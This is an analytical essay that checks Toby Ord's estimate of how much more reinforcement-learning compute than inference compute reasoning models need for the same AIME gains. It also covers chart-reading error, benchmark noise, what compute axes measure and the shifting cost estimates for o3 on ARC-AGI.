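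Most of the mismatch came from rounding. The published paper gave β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the value 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source files. The formula raises the number of tokens to the power of β, so at 100 billion tokens the rounded exponent makes the data term about 13% too large. A reader who fits an exponent to a chart and rounds it can make the same mistake.

Rounding did not explain the narrow confidence interval that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with compute. Their interval ran from 0.454 to 0.455, while Besiroglu and colleagues calculated one about 50 times wider. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the narrower interval would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

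After the first version of the critique appeared, the original authors confirmed the mistake. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, explained that they had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that the fitting program stopped before reaching the best values. The program also stopped early each time they refitted the formula to a random resample of the data to estimate the uncertainty, so the results barely moved from their starting point and the interval was far too narrow.

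The correction did not change the practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the method under various changes to the analysis and confirmed the original guidance.

Errors in reading the figure probably don't explain the disagreement, especially since Sun and Xiao reached a similar result from a different figure in the same paper. That figure showed the loss on an axis instead of by colour, which avoided the limit of 256 shades. They recovered data for 115 models and got a confidence interval about 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the width of the original.

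The reconstruction depended on the labelled axes. The figure did not show training tokens directly, but a reader can calculate them from compute and parameters using the formula compute = 6 × parameters × tokens. If both axes had shown only relative numbers, every token count would have been wrong by the same unknown factor. The fit would still have given the correct exponents, as with OpenAI's GPT-4 curve, but it could not have shown whether the best ratio was 20 tokens per parameter or 70. Without any scale on the axes, a reader could not have recovered even the exponents.

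## Measuring the slope and the compute ratio

Ord derived a 10,000-fold ratio from the spans of the o1 chart by comparing the slopes of the two panels and extending the RL line to a 60-point rise.

### Ord's calculation

Ord published the estimate on 20 October 2025 and revised it the following month without changing the readings or the result. The revision is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, according to the Oxford archive where Ord deposited it.

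With both spans at two orders of magnitude, his readings of the o1 chart (about 20% to 80% for inference and 33% to 66% for RL) give these slopes:

inference: (80 − 20) ÷ 2 = 30 points per order of magnitude

RL: (66 − 33) ÷ 2 = 16.5 points per order of magnitude

Ord described the RL slope as "almost exactly half" of the inference slope. At half the slope, improving from 20% to 80% takes four orders of magnitude more RL compute (10,000 times), compared with two orders of magnitude more inference compute (100 times).

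On his own readings, though, the RL slope is 55% of the inference slope. If it were exactly half, or 15 points per order of magnitude, the RL line would have ended at 63% instead of 66%. The compute ratio would then be 10,000 instead of about 4,300.

### The o3 training chart

Ord checked the result against the training chart from OpenAI's o3 launch video. The chart covers four orders of magnitude of compute, three for o1 and one for o3, and he reads the AIME score as rising from about 26% to 88% over that range. He drew a line with the slope that would take a model from 20% to 80% with 10,000 times more compute, and found that the results matched it. His readings give a slope of 62 ÷ 4, or 15.5 points per order of magnitude, close to the 16.5 in the o1 chart.

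In an earlier article, Epoch AI read the same chart and estimated that the first version of o1 scored around 25% and used four orders of magnitude less compute than o3. It also concluded that the axis most likely shows RL compute. The two readings agree on the compute span and differ by about one percentage point on the lowest score.

The o3 chart covers almost the whole climb in question. Extending its line from 26% down to 20% takes only a 2.4-fold change in compute. The o1 line has to be extended about 6-fold at the bottom and 7-fold at the top. In their RL experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that predictions for mathematics were highly reliable up to about twice the compute they had fitted. Their models were small, so the limit may be different for o1, but extending a line 7-fold is clearly riskier than extending it 2.4-fold.

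However, three of the o3 chart's four orders of magnitude come from o1's training, possibly from the same run that produced the RL panel of the o1 chart, so the o3 chart is not an independent second measurement. Only the last order of magnitude is certain to be new. It shows that scores kept rising with o3, but it can't show whether another model, trained with a different method, would have had the same slope.

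### Straight lines and S-curves

If the score rises in a straight line, the ratio for a climb of 60 points is 10^(60 ÷ slope):

o1 chart: 60 ÷ 16.5 = 3.64 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300-fold

o3 chart: 60 ÷ 15.5 = 3.87 orders of magnitude, or about 7,400-fold

Ord presumes that the straight line is the middle of an S-curve, so the calculation is worth repeating with one. The simplest is a logistic curve, which runs from 0% to 100% and is steepest at 50%. It is easiest to work with in odds (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones), because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same number.

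A score of 20% means odds of 0.25, and a score of 80% means odds of 4, so the climb multiplies the odds by 16. In the o1 chart, the odds rise from 0.49 at 33% to 1.94 at 66%. That is a factor of 3.94 over two orders of magnitude, or 1.985 for each. The number of orders of magnitude needed for a factor of 16 is:

log(16) ÷ log(1.985) = 4.04

This gives a ratio of about 11,000. The odds roughly double with each tenfold increase in RL compute, so raising them by a factor of 16, which is four doublings, takes about four tenfold increases.

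In the o3 chart, the odds rise from 0.35 at 26% to 7.33 at 88%. That is a factor of 20.9 over four orders of magnitude of compute, or a factor of 2.14 per order of magnitude. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 3.65 orders of magnitude, or about 4,500 times as much compute.

| Chart | Score | Span (orders of magnitude) | Ratio from a straight line | Ratio from a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
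| o1, RL panel | 33% to 66% | 2 | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| o3 launch video | 26% to 88% | 4 | 7,400 | 4,500 |

Fitting a logistic curve raises one ratio and lowers the other because the two charts cover different parts of the curve. The o1 dots lie in the steep middle, so a straight line through them is too steep for the flatter stretches below 33% and above 66%. The o3 dots continue past 80%, where the curve flattens, so a straight line through them underestimates the slope between 20% and 80%.

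A good fit wouldn't settle which shape is right. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the early part of their RL runs, and each explained over 99% of the variation on average. They treat the straight line as an approximation to the S-curve, whose plateau typically appears too late in training for most RL runs with limited compute to reach. The difference between the two columns is therefore part of the uncertainty.

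The exponent ratio varies much less than the compute ratio. Dividing each of the four results, in orders of magnitude, by the two orders of magnitude that inference needs gives exponent ratios between 1.8 and 2.0. Ord's rounding to 2 is fair on an S-curve, since each tenfold increase in compute quadruples the odds in the inference panel and doubles them in the RL panel.

This also makes a more modest version of Ord's claim safer. He wrote that a tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain as a threefold increase in inference compute. With exponent ratios from 1.8 to 2.0, the inference increase is between 3.1-fold and 3.6-fold, whereas the four estimates of the 10,000-fold figure range from 4,300 to 11,000, a factor of about 2.5.

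### Errors in reading the scores

Ord gives his readings as approximate. Suppose that each end of the o1 line could be off by 3 points, and that the two errors are independent. They would partly cancel in some cases, so the usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points

The gain of 33 points could then be from 28.8 to 37.2. A gain of 28.8 gives a slope of 14.4 points per order of magnitude and a straight-line ratio of about 15,000. A gain of 37.2 gives a slope of 18.6 and a ratio of about 1,700. If both readings were off by the full 3 points in opposite directions, the ratio could be from 1,200 to 28,000.

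The same errors matter less in the o3 chart because its gain is almost twice as large. Applying them to the logistic curves requires converting each 3-point error into a change in log-odds. That change is larger near the top of the scale than in the middle.

| Chart | Range from a straight line | Range from a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| o1, RL panel | 1,700 to 15,000 | 3,500 to 50,000 |
| o3 launch video | 4,200 to 14,000 | 2,000 to 12,000 |

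Ord's figure of 10,000 falls within all four ranges, but so does 5,000. The charts support a ratio in the thousands, perhaps around 10,000, but nothing more precise. They do rule out equal returns from RL and inference. If the RL line were as steep as the inference line, it would have risen 60 points over two orders of magnitude instead of 33, and a few points of error can't explain that difference.

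These ranges are for the climb from 20% to 80%. The ratio needed to match 100 times more inference also depends on the inference panel, which has its own reading errors. For the o1 chart, the straight-line ratio is 4,300 with an inference gain of 60 points, but it would be 2,500 with a gain of 56 and 7,600 with a gain of 64.

Careful measurement can reduce this error. If the vertical axis is 300 pixels tall and runs from 0% to 100%, a 3-pixel error is one percentage point. With an error of one point at each end, the straight-line range for o1 narrows to between 3,100 and 6,300. The choice of curve then affects the estimate more than the reading error does, and noise in the scores may too.

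### Noise in AIME scores

The AIME has only 30 questions a year, split across two papers, so each question is worth 3.3 points. A model also chooses its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that determines those choices. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1, with the most variation on the two smallest benchmarks, including AIME 2024.

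The upper figure is probably the gap between runs and not a standard deviation, because the standard deviation of a single run can't exceed about 9 points if a model's answers to the 30 questions are independent. Even so, two single runs could easily differ by more than the 3 points that separate a ratio of 4,300 from one of 10,000.

Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the rule: with K attempts per question, the variance due to the model's randomness falls to 1/K of its original value. In an example where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, that variance averages 1/6 per question. With 30 questions, the standard deviation of the score is then:

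√(1 ÷ (6 × 30 × K)) = 7.5 points ÷ √K

The table shows this calculation for both ends of the o1 RL line, with the errors combined as before and converted using the straight-line formula.

| Attempts per question | Standard deviation of one score | Standard deviation of the gain | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 10.5 points | 570 to 220,000 |
| 4 | 3.7 points | 5.3 points | 1,400 to 21,000 |
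| 16 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | 2,300 to 9,000 |
| 64 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points | 3,100 to 6,100 |

The chart would be useless for this purpose if its scores came from single attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 10 runs, and some developers do many more. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports AIME scores averaged over 64 attempts. With that many, noise would matter less than the choice of curve.

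OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts each dot in the o1 chart represents. The headline score must be an average over multiple attempts, because 74.4% of 30 questions is 22.3, which is not a whole number. OpenAI also took 64 samples per problem to find o1's most common answers, so it had enough data for a precise pass@1 score. It may not have done this for every dot, but dots with 7 points of noise would not lie close to a straight line.

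Repeated attempts can't remove the error that comes from having only 30 questions. In the same example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, they remove at most two-thirds of the variance. For a 30-question test, the remaining third corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which matters to anyone who uses an AIME score to judge a model's general mathematical ability.

It matters less for a slope, because every dot in a panel comes from the same test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing two models question by question for this reason. The variance of the difference between two scores is:

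Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is large when the same questions are easy or hard for both models. An unusually easy set of questions then raises both scores and has little effect on the gain, though it has some, because training helps with some questions more than others. A reader also cannot make this comparison from a chart, which gives only the average for each dot.

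Scores also vary with test settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, moved scores by up to 15 points, and that running the same model on different hardware moved AIME scores by up to 8 points. If OpenAI used the same settings for every dot in a panel, the slope would be mostly unaffected. But the o1 and o3 charts appeared seven months apart, and a change of settings between them could explain some of the difference in their slopes.

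### Few dots, chosen by the company

Adding dots between the two ends of a fitted line reduces the error in its slope, but slowly. With three evenly spaced dots, the middle one doesn't make the slope any more precise. Six dots reduce the error by about 15% compared with using only the two end dots, and ten reduce it by about 30%. The dots in between are more useful for showing whether the trend curves.

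Even these modest gains assume that the dots' errors are independent. The dots on a training curve are probably snapshots of one model at different stages, so they share its training data, its starting model and every other choice that OpenAI made. A whole panel may therefore amount to a single observation of how RL scales in general. This supports Epoch AI's objection that the data on RL scaling are thin more strongly than the number of dots alone does.

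OpenAI also chose which results to publish. It would be unlikely to include a stalled training run in a launch post, so the published lines may be steeper and smoother than typical ones. This could affect both panels, and it could raise or lower the ratio between them. The released model's score of 74.4% does not match the top of either panel, which Ord reads as about 66% for RL and 80% for inference. OpenAI does not explain in the post which versions or settings the dots represent.

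The two training charts use different versions of AIME, as Ord acknowledges. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that performance differs widely between years of the test. A uniformly harder set of questions would move the curve to the right without changing the ratio between the compute needed for 20% and for 80%. A set with a wider range of difficulty would stretch the curve and raise the ratio, because the model would solve the easy questions early in training and the hard ones much later. The difference between slopes of 15.5 and 16.5 points per order of magnitude could therefore come from the tests.

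Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that models trained with RL scored significantly lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, a pattern they associate with overfitting to the older test. They tested small public models, not OpenAI's. If OpenAI's models overfit in the same way, a slope measured on a familiar test would overstate the returns to RL.

### Ceilings below 100%

The logistic calculation assumes that enough RL compute would eventually bring the score to 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* instead fits S-curves with a separate ceiling for each training method. The paper illustrates how one run can improve faster at first and still end up below a slower run with a higher ceiling, so a slope measured early in training doesn't show where the ceiling is.

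A lower ceiling changes Ord's ratio considerably, as the table shows for an S-curve that starts at 0%.

| Ceiling | Ratio from the o1 chart | Ratio from the o3 chart |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11,000 | 4,500 |
| 95% | 13,000 | 2,600 |
| 90% | 19,000 | 700 |

A lower ceiling makes o1's climb from 66% to 80% harder. It also means o3 used much of its compute to gain the last few points below the ceiling, so it must have passed through the middle quickly. At a ceiling of 90%, the result depends heavily on the 2-point gap between the ceiling and o3's final score, and a reader could not measure that gap reliably.

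A ceiling as low as 90% is unlikely, though. With that ceiling, the curve would flatten well before 88%, but Ord found that the o3 results stayed on his straight line. Errors in the questions or answer key don't seem to impose a low ceiling either, at least for AIME 2025, since OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% when it could run Python code. Most AIME tests exclude that tool, so the score does not establish the ceiling for RL without tools.

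### The shift in tokens between models

Ord also compared models at different levels of inference compute, without using the training curves. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same gain, a model with ten times the RL compute should match its predecessor's scores with half an order of magnitude less inference compute, or about a third of the tokens. In OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3, he found that o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the inference compute, as predicted.

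This is the best of Ord's further checks because OpenAI published the tenfold increase in training compute. It still can't narrow the estimate much. The exponent ratio is 1 ÷ log₁₀(s), where s is the measured shift, so a small change in s has a large effect on the ratio.

| Shift in inference compute | Exponent ratio | RL increase that matches 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 106,000-fold |
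| 3-fold | 2.1 | 16,000-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 4,700-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 2,100-fold |

A shift of "about three" is compatible with any of these rows. The calculation also assumes that the ratio of costs equals the ratio of tokens, and that extra RL compute caused the whole shift. o3 may also have had better training data or methods, and Epoch AI raised the possibility that such improvements had caused most of the progress in reasoning models. If they caused half of the shift on a logarithmic scale, the extra RL compute would have had the same effect as only a 1.7-fold increase in inference. The exponent ratio would then be about 4, and RL would look much worse than Ord estimated.

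For o3 and GPT-5, Ord found another roughly threefold shift on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. He wrote that this would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not published the increase. The same shift would mean an exponent ratio of 1 if GPT-5 used three times as much RL compute as o3, and about 4 if it used 100 times as much. The result is consistent with Ord's estimate but can't confirm it, because the tenfold increase is an assumption.

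Ord had no comparable training curves from other companies. He argued that their models are roughly as good as OpenAI's, which suggests that none of them gets notably better returns from RL. This is weak evidence, since a company with better returns could have used less compute or started RL from a weaker model.

### A possible reason for the lower slope

In an online discussion of the essay, Ord and a commenter named Jacob considered whether longer answers could explain why RL has about half the slope of inference. Ord pointed to DeepSeek's R1 paper, where the average answer grew steadily during RL, from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises linearly with the logarithm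 of the number of steps would then have half that slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Jacob agreed with the calculation and generalised it. If length grows as the number of steps to the power k, the slope falls by a factor of k + 1. With the R1 figures, the slope falls by somewhat less than half, because answers started at 500 tokens instead of zero. Between step 800 and step 8,000, total tokens grow about 51-fold, which lowers the slope by a factor of 1.7.

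Ord offered this explanation tentatively and said it rested on some large assumptions. One is that RL would scale as well as inference if answers stayed the same length, which neither o1 panel can show. The explanation also applies DeepSeek's answer lengths to an OpenAI model. If the explanation is right, the exponent ratio depends partly on how a company trains its models. Jacob suggested that controlling answer length could improve the ratio.

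## Checking what the axis measures

OpenAI did not define "compute" on the o1 or o3 chart, so a reader can measure a span on the axis correctly and still apply the ratio to the wrong quantity.

### What a training axis can count

A training axis could count at least four different quantities. The last column assumes that everything apart from RL stays the same size.

| Quantity | What it includes | What a tenfold step along the axis would mean |
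|---|---|---|
| RL compute | Writing answers and adjusting the model | Ten times as much RL |
| RL and fine-tuning | Also training on written examples of reasoning | More than ten times as much RL |
| Total training compute | Also pretraining | Usually far more than ten times as much RL |
| Development compute | Also experiments and abandoned runs | Depends on how much research preceded each model |

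Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute on fine-tuning and then increases RL compute from 1 unit to 1,090. RL compute rises by three orders of magnitude, but an axis that counts both would run from 11 units to 1,100, which is only two. If the o1 axis counts both, the RL slope would be about 11 points per order of magnitude instead of 16.5, and the climb from 20% to 80% would take about 330,000 times more RL compute instead of 4,300 times. Reading the axis as RL compute alone would then make RL look much better than it is.

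A large fixed amount should also bend the line. The early increases in RL would barely move the dots to the right, so they would rise steeply at first and then level off. The o1 dots lie close to a straight line, but this is only weak evidence against such an amount, because the flat lower part of an S-curve could cancel the effect.

The fixed amount can't be larger than the total at the leftmost dot. One order of magnitude further right, it makes up at most a tenth of the total, so ratios read from the axis are almost correct for RL. A reader who worries about fine-tuning can therefore leave out the first order of magnitude and measure the slope over the rest. This works only if the fixed amount is the same for every dot.

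Fine-tuning is a source of confusion. Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft used less than 0.01% as much compute on RL for Phi-4-reasoning as on pretraining, yet the model scored well on benchmarks. Before RL, Microsoft had fine-tuned it on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. On an axis that counted only RL, the model would seem to have gained its abilities with almost no compute. The compute used to generate the o3-mini examples might not appear on any of the four axes.

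### Epoch AI's argument about the o3 axis

The presenters of the o3 launch video didn't explain the compute axis, so Epoch AI inferred from the scores that it most likely shows RL compute. If the axis included pretraining, OpenAI would have trained the first version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute, yet that version scored about 25% on AIME. A model with so little training would probably have solved almost none of the problems, since frontier models struggled with AIME until late 2024 and even GPT-4o, with its pretraining complete, scored only 9% to 12%.

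Epoch AI added that the score would be especially unlikely if the dot represented a snapshot of the full-sized o1 rather than a smaller, more efficient model. The chart would also make little sense as a record of total compute, because OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 without most of their pretraining.

This is a strong argument against total training compute, but it doesn't distinguish between the other candidates. A model that had finished pretraining and then received a little fine-tuning and RL could plausibly score 25%, whether or not OpenAI counted the fine-tuning.

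OpenAI's written announcement of o3 supports the same reading. The tenfold increase appears there under the heading "Continuing to scale reinforcement learning", and Epoch AI considered it almost certain that the figure refers to the reasoning stage. The figure matches the last order of magnitude on the chart, which suggests that OpenAI counted compute the same way in both places but doesn't show what it counted.

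Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it measures training compute for reasoning models. The largest uncertainty is experiments, because a company may have to run many in parallel to find out which problems, scoring methods and techniques work, and together they could use far more compute than the final run. Even relatively open developers don't publish how much compute their experiments use.

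Counting experiments changes the compute ratio between two models only if the experiments used a different multiple of the final run's compute for each model. Suppose OpenAI had used 9 units on experiments and 1 on the final run for o1, then 50 on each for o3. Total compute would have risen tenfold, from 10 units to 100, while the final run grew 50-fold. The gap between the two measures narrows in this example, and Epoch AI expects it to narrow somewhat as the methods mature.

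If the o1 dots come from a single run, experiments probably don't affect the distances between them, because there is no natural way to assign part of a research programme to each stage of a run. Experiments could affect the step from o1 to o3. They also matter to anyone turning a ratio into a budget, since a company pays for failed attempts too.

### Snapshots and separate runs

Developers can produce a training curve by saving snapshots, called checkpoints, of one model as it trains. They can instead train several models from the same starting point, each with a different compute budget. Both methods can produce rising dots on a chart, but the slopes may differ.

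A snapshot taken after 1% of a run may score lower than the best model the company could have trained with that much compute. The company chose the settings and the order of the problems for the whole run, and it might have reached a higher score with choices made for a short one. In that case, the left end of a curve made from snapshots would be too low and the slope too steep, so a reader would overestimate the gain from more compute.

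The o3 chart may combine both methods, with snapshots for the o1 dots and a separate run for o3. The distance from o1 to o3 could then be a correct compute ratio even if part of the gain came from starting o3 with a better pretrained model.

### Tokens, dollars and time

Inference axes have a different problem because companies and testers measure inference in several units, and the ratio between two models depends on the unit. In this invented example, a new model matches an old one's score with a third of the tokens.

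| | Old model | New model | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 300 billion | 0.33 |
| Tokens per answer | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Compute per answer | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1 |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $30 | 0.33 |
| Cost per answer | $0.30 | $0.30 | 1 |
| Tokens per second | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Time per answer | 300 seconds | 200 seconds | 1.5 |

The new model's dot would be almost half an order of magnitude to the left of the old one's on an axis of tokens, but the two dots would coincide on an axis of dollars or FLOP. The new model saves its users some time but no money, because each token costs three times as much.

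Ord found that o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the inference compute. If he measured this on OpenAI's cost chart, the result also depends on token prices. The software developer Simon Willison noted that o3 was a bit cheaper per token than o1. If OpenAI used its public prices, part of the threefold saving came from the lower price. The saving in tokens was then less than threefold, which would raise the exponent ratio.

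OpenAI also wrote that o3 performed better than o1 in ChatGPT "at equal latency and cost". This claim is about time and money, and could be true whether o3 wrote more or fewer tokens than o1.

### Longer answers and more attempts

A company can increase test-time compute by letting a model write a longer answer or by having it make many attempts and combining the results. The o1 chart shows pass@1, so its test-time axis probably refers to longer reasoning within a single attempt. ARC Prize's test of o3 in December 2024 varied the number of attempts instead.

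OpenAI chose two compute settings for the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) labels the one with less compute "high-efficiency" and the one with more "low-efficiency", which makes the results easy to misread. Here, "low setting" and "high setting" refer to the amount of compute. The results below are for the 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept out of public view.

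| Measure | Low setting | High setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 | 171 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion | 170 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 | 11 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% | |

ARC Prize said the high setting used roughly 172 times the compute of the low one, which is consistent with the increase in attempts and tokens. The time rose only about 11-fold, presumably because OpenAI ran many attempts at once. The score rose 5.3 points per order of magnitude of compute but 11.5 points per order of magnitude of time, so the same results would look more than twice as steep on a chart with minutes on its axis.

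The factor of 172 fits ARC Prize's other set, 400 public puzzles, much less well. The number of attempts again rose from 6 to 1,024, but the number of tokens rose only 86-fold, from 111 million to 9.5 billion. The average attempt was about half as long on the high setting, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

A reader also cannot combine the slope from this test with the slope from the o1 chart. The benchmarks differ, and a model that makes a thousand separate attempts uses its compute differently from one that reasons a thousand times longer. A system that makes separate attempts also needs some way of settling on an answer. ARC Prize could only speculate that a separate evaluator model guided o3, and it is unclear whether the token counts would include such a model's tokens.

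### The missing cost of o3

ARC Prize initially withheld the cost of the high setting. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted its explanation that the costs were "not available" because OpenAI had not settled the pricing. But the same note gave the factor of 172, and ARC Prize had published a cost of about $20 per puzzle for the low setting. Multiplying the two gives about $3,440 per puzzle for the high setting.

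Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* later put the first estimate at about $3,400 and attributed it to ARC Prize. Ord used about $3,000, and Futurism wrote "well over $1,000".

Willison applied the same method to the public puzzles. He multiplied the $6,677 cost of the low setting by 172 and got roughly $1.15 million. At the same price per token, 9.5 billion tokens would have cost about $570,000. His arithmetic was correct, but the cost depended on the number of tokens, which had increased only half as much as the number of attempts.

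ARC Prize then changed the price twice. The original $6,677 for 111 million tokens works out at $60 per million, which was OpenAI's price for o1's output. On 24 March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a version of o1 that runs for longer before answering, which Willison lists at $600 per million. On 10 December 2025, it switched to OpenAI's price for o3-pro, $80 per million.

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Low setting, per puzzle | High setting, per puzzle |
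|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | Withheld, about $3,400 by multiplication |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | About $34,000, usually reported as $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The number of tokens was the same in all three estimates. Within a year, the cost rose tenfold and then fell by a factor of 7.5, although the test did not change.

OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so no official price could settle the matter. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that OpenAI confirmed the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model and did not offer the same amount of test-time compute. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) reported that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, defended the o1-pro price as a closer proxy because of the amount of test-time compute involved.

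That reasoning may double-count some compute. o3's token totals rise in step with the number of attempts on the hidden puzzles, so they appear to include every attempt. If o1-pro's price is high because the model does extra work that its users' token counts leave out, applying that price to o3's full total would count that work twice. Using o3-pro's price may cause the same problem.

### How the conclusions moved

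In his Forethought essay, Ord drew two conclusions from the original chart. One was that the high setting would become affordable in about five years. He compared its cost of $3,000 per puzzle with the $3 it takes to pay a person, a 1,000-fold difference, and calculated from Epoch AI's estimates that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut costs about fourfold a year.

At $30,000 per puzzle, the gap would be 10,000-fold and would take 6.6 years to close at the same rate. At $4,560, it would take 5.3 years. The tenfold revision added less than two years because the time depends on the logarithm of the cost. The rate of improvement matters more. If costs fell threefold a year instead of fourfold, the original gap would take 6.3 years to close.

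Ord's other conclusion, that o3 seemed to give better results than o1 for the same cost, was much more sensitive to the revision. He had already called the evidence weak because nobody had published results for the two models at the same inference cost. The March repricing moved the o3 dots an order of magnitude to the right but did not move the o1 trend. Ord then found o3 "barely above the o1 trend" and wrote that he was less impressed. He thought OpenAI's use of ARC-AGI puzzles in o3's training could easily explain the remaining advantage. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set.

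The December 2025 price undoes most of that shift. At $26 per puzzle, the low setting is only about a tenth of an order of magnitude to the right of its original position, so the case for o3 over o1 is nearly as strong as it first looked. But o3-pro came out in June 2025, six months after the test, and its price may reflect savings OpenAI had made since then, so comparing it with o1's earlier price could make o3 look better than it should. Plotting tokens instead of prices would avoid this problem, but o3 may use more arithmetic per token than o1, and OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

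ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit, and ARC Prize had accepted o3's low setting because the whole test cost less than that. At the o1-pro price used in the repricing, the same test would have cost about $20,000, too much to qualify. Yet ARC Prize removed only the high setting from its chart. Ord took the limit to be $10,000 per puzzle rather than for the whole test.

Even ARC Prize's current table appears to mix two models' prices. For the public puzzles, it lists $167 per puzzle on the low setting, which matches the o1-pro price, and $1,900 on the high setting, which matches the o3-pro price. Dividing one by the other would suggest that the high setting used 11 times as much compute, but the increase measured in tokens is 86-fold.

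Later comparisons depend on which estimate a writer picks. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a newsletter article about GPT-5.2, calls the model's gains in computational efficiency "stark" and measures them against a cost of roughly $4,500 per puzzle a year earlier. Measured against the March 2025 estimate of $30,000, the same gain would have looked almost seven times as large.

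## Testing the inference curve with outside measurements

Anyone with access to a reasoning model can change how much it writes before answering, count the tokens and score the answers. Outsiders can therefore test the inference panel of the o1 chart by plotting their own measurements on an axis with numbers. They can't test the RL panel this way, because they would have to repeat OpenAI's training. Ord read a slope of 30 percentage points per order of magnitude from the inference panel, and this is the figure to test. At that slope, 100 times more compute takes a model from 20% to 80%.

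### A reconstruction with o1-mini

Hugh Zhang tested the inference curve in September 2024, within weeks of the launch. OpenAI had not yet released the full o1, so he used o1-mini, a smaller public model from the same family. He gave it 30 AIME problems and asked in the prompt for shorter or longer reasoning. For larger budgets, he had the model answer each problem repeatedly and took the most common answer. The score stopped improving at about 70%, with about 2¹⁷ (131,072) tokens per problem.

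Zhang's result confirms that, in a model outsiders can use, AIME accuracy rises with the number of tokens and eventually stops rising. It can't confirm OpenAI's slope, because a smaller model may have a different curve and voting uses compute differently from longer reasoning. In OpenAI's own test of o1, voting over 64 answers added only about 5 points per order of magnitude. More votes also stop helping once the most common answer to each problem has settled, whether or not that answer is right. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's own single-attempt score for o1-mini as 70%. Zhang's voting ended at about the same score, so his plateau may be a limit of voting rather than of longer reasoning.

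Controlling the length of a model's reasoning by prompt is also unreliable. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to follow instructions such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens", then tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Tokens requested | Thinking tokens written | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% |
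| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% |

The model wrote roughly the same amount each time. These scores would rise 13 points over 1.2 orders of magnitude if plotted against the tokens requested, but that rise wouldn't show the effect of inference compute. Muennighoff and colleagues cite Zhang and Chen for evidence that o1-mini doesn't follow token instructions either. An inference curve should therefore be plotted against the tokens a model wrote.

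### Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking

Epoch AI publishes a table of benchmark scores with the average number of output tokens per answer. It includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens. These are two settings of one model, so training is the same at both ends of a line drawn between them. The benchmarks are OTIS Mock AIME, which has practice problems in the style of the AIME contest; MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of school competition mathematics; and GPQA Diamond.

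| Benchmark | Without thinking | With thinking | Points per order of magnitude | Change in odds per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | 22% at 1,436 tokens | 58% at 26,990 tokens | 28 | 3.5-fold |
| MATH level 5 | 68% at 823 tokens | 91% at 13,667 tokens | 19 | 3.6-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 66% at 591 tokens | 77% at 13,013 tokens | 8 | 1.5-fold |

The slope on Mock AIME is very close to the 30 points of the o1 panel. The slope on MATH level 5 is much lower, mostly because Claude started at 68%, where an S-curve is already flattening. Measured in odds, the two mathematics tests are almost identical, and both are near the o1 panel's fourfold increase per order of magnitude. GPQA Diamond is less responsive even in odds.

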